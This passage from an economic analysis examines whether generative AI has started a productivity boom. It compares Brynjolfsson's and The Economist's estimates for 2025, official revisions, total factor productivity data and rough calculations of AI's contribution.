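The comparison with the computer is weakest on installation costs. Williams told Hsu that a GPT model takes much less investment and fewer changes than tractors or electricity did. In a call centre, according to Hsu, engineers mostly redirect the caller's audio from a headset to a server. This should help AI spread faster than computers did, but it also makes the slow progress so far harder to explain. If firms struggle to benefit from something so cheap to install, cost is not what is holding them back, and cheaper models won't solve the problem.

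Better models might make the comparison with computers less fair. Computers also improved quickly for decades, but AI has become a different kind of tool since the Danish research. The 2024 study asked about the version of ChatGPT that ran on GPT-3.5, and the pay records end in December 2024. In August 2026, The Economist's *Whether office workers will actually use artificial intelligence is the next challenge* described engineers who dictate instructions to AI agents, which then write the code. Annual revenue at four AI-coding start-ups had grown from about \$800m to \$6bn in little over a year. Companies may need to reorganise less around an agent that can do a whole job than around a chatbot that helps with parts of one.

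Coding may be a special case, as the article points out. AI companies can train on huge amounts of public code, and software tests catch many mistakes. Engineers also like trying new tools, whereas call-centre staff have little freedom or incentive to experiment.

The history of computers is little help in predicting when an AI boom might come. Fifteen years passed between IBM's first personal computer in 1981 and the productivity revival of 1996. The same delay after ChatGPT would put an AI boom in 2037, and half the delay would put it in 2030, so the lack of an obvious boom after four years is weak evidence that none is coming. The computer's late success also doesn't mean that AI will repeat it. Computers and electricity are famous examples of delayed gains because the gains arrived, and such examples leave out the technologies whose gains never did.

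## Does faster productivity growth since 2025 show that an AI boom has begun?

Erik Brynjolfsson, who helped devise the J-curve theory, thinks the wait for AI's gains is ending. In February 2026 he wrote in the Financial Times that American productivity had grown by roughly 2.7 per cent in 2025, almost double its 1.4 per cent average over the past decade. That same month an unsigned article in The Economist put the figure at about 1.9 per cent and found little sign of AI in it. Williams and Brynjolfsson do not appear to have debated the figures in public, and the article is the closest thing to a reply from Williams's side.

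### The case for a boom

Brynjolfsson started from the news that statisticians had cut their count of American payroll growth by about 403,000 jobs. GDP had still kept growing, at a rate of 3.7 per cent in the fourth quarter, and the same output from fewer workers means higher productivity. *You see tech and AI everywhere but in the productivity statistics*, a post on Tyler Cowen and Alex Tabarrok's blog Marginal Revolution, quotes the main passage of this argument. It allows for caution about such statistics but adds that "they hardly push the other way".

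The revision removed 403,000 jobs, about a quarter of a per cent of America's roughly 160m payroll jobs, so it adds at most about 0.25 percentage points to a year's productivity growth. The output figure contributed more to that growth.

Brynjolfsson believes that firms are leaving the investment phase of the J-curve and entering a "harvest phase", in which their earlier efforts produce measurable output. He also has a bet on productivity growth with Robert Gordon, the economist whose history of growth The Economist used in its article on jobs. According to a newsletter article, *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Brynjolfsson wins if output per hour in American businesses outside farming grows by more than 1.8 per cent a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Gordon thought that unlikely, since the average for the 2010s was 1.1 per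 cent. The newsletter's writer and Brynjolfsson co-founded Workhelix, which helps companies adopt AI, so both have a commercial interest in an AI boom.

Brynjolfsson is ahead. In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put productivity growth at 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019. From that point, he would lose only if growth averaged less than about 1.2 per cent a year until the end of 2029, slower than the 1.5 per cent a year of 2007–19.

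But Brynjolfsson could win the bet without any help from generative AI. The bet counts productivity growth from every cause, and almost three of its ten years had passed when ChatGPT came out. Daniel Rock, who worked on the J-curve with Brynjolfsson and expects him to win, told the newsletter's writer that the AI now showing up in the figures is probably the machine learning of the 2010s. Rock thinks generative AI is still too new to show up, so although he is one of the optimists, he agrees with Williams about the technology Williams has mostly been writing about.

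The economist Filippo Bontadini and co-authors have found that software and related research account for half of recent productivity growth. This supports the broader claim that digital technology is raising productivity, but software also includes payroll systems and warehouse programs unrelated to AI.

### Why one estimate was 2.7 and the other 1.9

Much of the gap comes from the fourth quarter of 2025. Brynjolfsson's figure of 3.7 per cent for GDP growth was presumably a forecast, because a government shutdown had delayed the official figures and none has come close to it. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 4th Quarter and Year 2025* (2026), published on 20 February, gave 1.4 per cent, which The Economist used. Fox Business' *US economy grew at 0.5% in fourth quarter* reports that the bureau later cut its estimate to 0.7 per cent and then to 0.5 per cent.

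Simple arithmetic nearly reproduces Brynjolfsson's result. GDP shrank at an annual rate of 0.6 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, then grew at 3.8 and 4.4 per cent in the next two. If growth in the fourth quarter is taken as 3.7 per cent, output at the end of the year is 2.8 per cent higher than a year earlier. Employment grew by about 0.1 per cent, so output per worker rose by 2.7 per cent. Brynjolfsson may have used a more elaborate method, but the match suggests that he was comparing the end of one year with the end of the next. The table shows the same calculation with the official figures.

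| Fourth-quarter GDP growth, annual rate | Output growth, end of 2024 to end of 2025 | After subtracting job growth |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% (Brynjolfsson) | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 1.4% (first official estimate) | 2.2% | 2.1% |
| 0.7% (first revision) | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% (second revision) | 2.0% | 1.9% |

The Economist compared all of 2025 with all of 2024, which makes the last quarter much less important. Lowering fourth-quarter growth from 3.7 to 1.4 per cent takes nearly 0.6 per cent off that quarter's output but only about 0.14 per cent off the year's average. The paper also used GDP and hours for the entire economy, whereas the official productivity series leaves out government, whose output the shutdown had held down.

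The first official productivity figures partly supported both sides. In the March edition of *Productivity and Costs* (2026), growth was 2.2 per cent from the 2024 average to the 2025 average, and 2.8 per cent from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. By August the bureau had lowered the annual-average figure to 2.1 per cent. It had also lowered the fourth-quarter figure for the business sector including farms from 2.8 to 2.5 per cent. The Economist's guess was therefore about 0.2 percentage points too low on its own measure, and Brynjolfsson's was probably about 0.2 points too high on his.

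Neither number indicates a boom like the one in computers, when productivity grew at an annual rate of 3 per cent for years. America's productivity has grown by 2.1 per cent a year since 2019, the same as its average since 1947.

### Has growth sped up since 2025?

The figures so far do not show that an AI boom has begun. Output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew by 2.0 per cent in 2023, 3.0 per cent in 2024 and 2.1 per cent in 2025. It also grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, the newest yearly figure, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' bulletin *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth was fastest in 2024, when far fewer people were using AI at work.

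The latest quarter looks much better. Productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), although in manufacturing it rose at only 0.3 per cent. Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that, three weeks after that release, government statisticians raised their estimate of GDP growth in the quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 per cent. If the whole revision came from non-farm businesses, which produce about 76 per cent of GDP, and the estimate of hours worked is unchanged, productivity grew at an annual rate of about 4.8 per cent in the quarter and by about 2.4 per cent over the year.

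That would be a good year, but an earlier strong quarter was followed by two much weaker ones. Productivity grew at a rate of 5.2 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, then at 1.6 and 0.8 per cent in the next two. The figures are also revised. The bureau first put growth in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.8 per cent, then cut it to 1.6, and Brown's chart now shows GDP growth of 0.2 per cent in that quarter. A single release is therefore weak evidence of a boom or a bust.

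### Other reasons for the growth of 2025

The Economist stressed that it is ordinary for strong output to coincide with weak hiring. Output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950. The Economist also offered causes unrelated to firms using AI well.

One was construction. Jason Furman estimates that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90 per cent of American GDP growth in the first half of 2025. The share was so high partly because GDP rose by only about 0.8 per cent over those six months, on the official figures of the time. Some of the money and workers would have gone elsewhere without AI, so the estimate doesn't mean that growth would have nearly vanished. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) gives an example from the third quarter of 2026. Investment in computers and related equipment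 grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent, while housing investment fell by 3.3 per cent because data centres squeezed out home building. Rising chip imports also offset part of the gain. Even so, construction made up enough of the growth that GDP figures alone can't show whether AI is useful.

The other causes are changes in who was working. Stricter immigration policy removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is relatively low, and employers cut temporary jobs sharply. Both changes raise average productivity. For example, if workers who produce half as much as the average made up 0.5 per cent of the workforce and all left, output per worker would rise by about 0.25 per cent. This explanation is plausible, but it is hard to weigh against AI because The Economist did not estimate the actual effect.

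### How much could AI have added?

The Economist did estimate AI's own contribution. It took the share of working hours that involve generative AI, which rose from 4.1 per cent in late 2024 to 5.7 per cent by mid-2025. It combined that rise with research on how much AI helps. A review by Maria del Rio-Chanona of University College London and colleagues found average productivity gains of 15 to 30 per cent in real workplaces. The sum is short:

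1.6 percentage points × 15% = 0.24 points

1.6 percentage points × 30% = 0.48 points

The paper rounded this to 0.25–0.5 percentage points of extra productivity growth over the past year, then concluded that AI "remains largely invisible in the macroeconomic data". Yet 0.25–0.5 points is 13 to 26 per cent of the 1.9 per cent growth it had estimated for 2025. If AI supplied that share, it would matter a great deal, even if nobody could detect it in the national total. Without AI, growth would have been about 1.4 to 1.65 per cent, close to the pace of 2007–19.

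The Danish research gives a rough check, as users there reported saving about 3 per cent of their working time. In America the share of workers using generative AI at work rose from 31 to 41 per cent in the year to November 2025. If those extra ten percentage points of workers each save 3 per cent, the gain is 0.3 points. The two estimates use different surveys and fall in the same range, but both assume that people turn saved time into output.

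The Economist thought its estimate was too high for that reason. Workers may spend the time they save on a break, or on checking and repairing what a chatbot wrote. The gains found in studies may also come from tasks that suit AI unusually well. But some of the paper's other assumptions made the estimate too low. Its figures for working hours cover less than a year. It counted only the additional hours spent with AI, and ignored the productivity gains from using better models in the first 4.1 per cent of hours. It also treated all hours alike, although an hour of a well-paid programmer's work usually adds more to GDP than an hour of a shop assistant's.

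| Assumption | AI's contribution to a year's growth, percentage points |
|---|---|
| The Economist's sum | 0.24–0.48 |
| Workers waste half the time they save | 0.12–0.24 |
| The rise in AI hours took nine months and continued at that pace | 0.32–0.64 |
| Gains on the existing AI hours also rose by five points | 0.45–0.69 |

The last three rows are illustrations, and nobody knows which is closest to the truth. All three values are nonzero, but well below the 1.5-point difference between the computer boom and the slow decades before it.

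### What is left after counting investment

In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, Frey (2026) cites growth of only 0.2 per cent over a year in the San Francisco Fed's adjusted total factor productivity series, which excludes the effects of extra equipment and harder work.

Frey calls this labour productivity, but the series measures TFP. He also compares it with a single quarter's annualised growth of 1.8 per cent. The contrast is larger when both figures cover a full year, because business output per hour grew by 2.5 per cent from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. By the growth-accounting identity, roughly 2.3 percentage points of that came from more capital, a more skilled workforce and more intensive use of existing staff and machines.

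This is the strongest statistical evidence against a boom in 2025. If firms were getting much more out of AI subscriptions, the gain should appear in TFP. The evidence does not rule out The Economist's 0.25–0.5 points, but if AI did add that much, the other influences on TFP must together have subtracted a little. That could easily happen in one year, given the measurement errors in TFP. Brynjolfsson could also reply that firms are still making investments that nobody counts, but that would put them in the early part of the J-curve, and he says they are leaving it.

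The timing also counts against an AI boom. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, point out that most of the pickup in American productivity growth came before today's AI. Syverson's estimate allows a rough check. If output per hour has grown by 2.1 per cent a year since the end of 2019 and by about 2.2 per cent a year since mid-2022, it must have grown by roughly 1.9 per cent a year between those dates. Growth averaged 1.5 per cent a year in 2007–19, so more than half of the improvement came before ChatGPT. The remaining 0.3 percentage points would fit a modest AI effect, but rounding alone could account for much of that.

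Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, and that growth may rise over the next several years as firms learn to use it. They also note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because software now includes AI features. If so, statisticians may be counting some of AI's benefit as inflation, which would slightly strengthen the optimists' case.

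### What managers report, and what happened in Britain

The Economist cites a study by Ivan Yotzov of the Bank of England and co-authors, in which executives used AI for only about 1.5 hours a week and nine out of ten senior managers saw no measurable improvement in labour productivity at their firms.

That makes a broad boom unlikely but is consistent with a small effect. If the remaining tenth of managers ran a tenth of the economy and AI had made their firms 5 per cent more productive, the national gain would be 0.5 per cent, the top of The Economist's range. Small gains are also hard for a manager to notice. Someone who uses AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, and works 15 to 30 per cent better in that time, becomes at most about 1 per cent more productive overall.

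Britain is a useful comparison because its firms can buy the same AI models. Aubrey's main figures show output per hour there growing by about 0.4 per cent a year since 2019, some 1.7 points slower than in America. If AI had added half a point a year in America and nothing in Britain, it would still explain less than a third of that gap, and it can't have added that much before ChatGPT existed. Most of America's lead must have other causes. The British figures also can't rule out an AI effect of half a point a year, because using job numbers from tax records instead changes measured growth by about that much.
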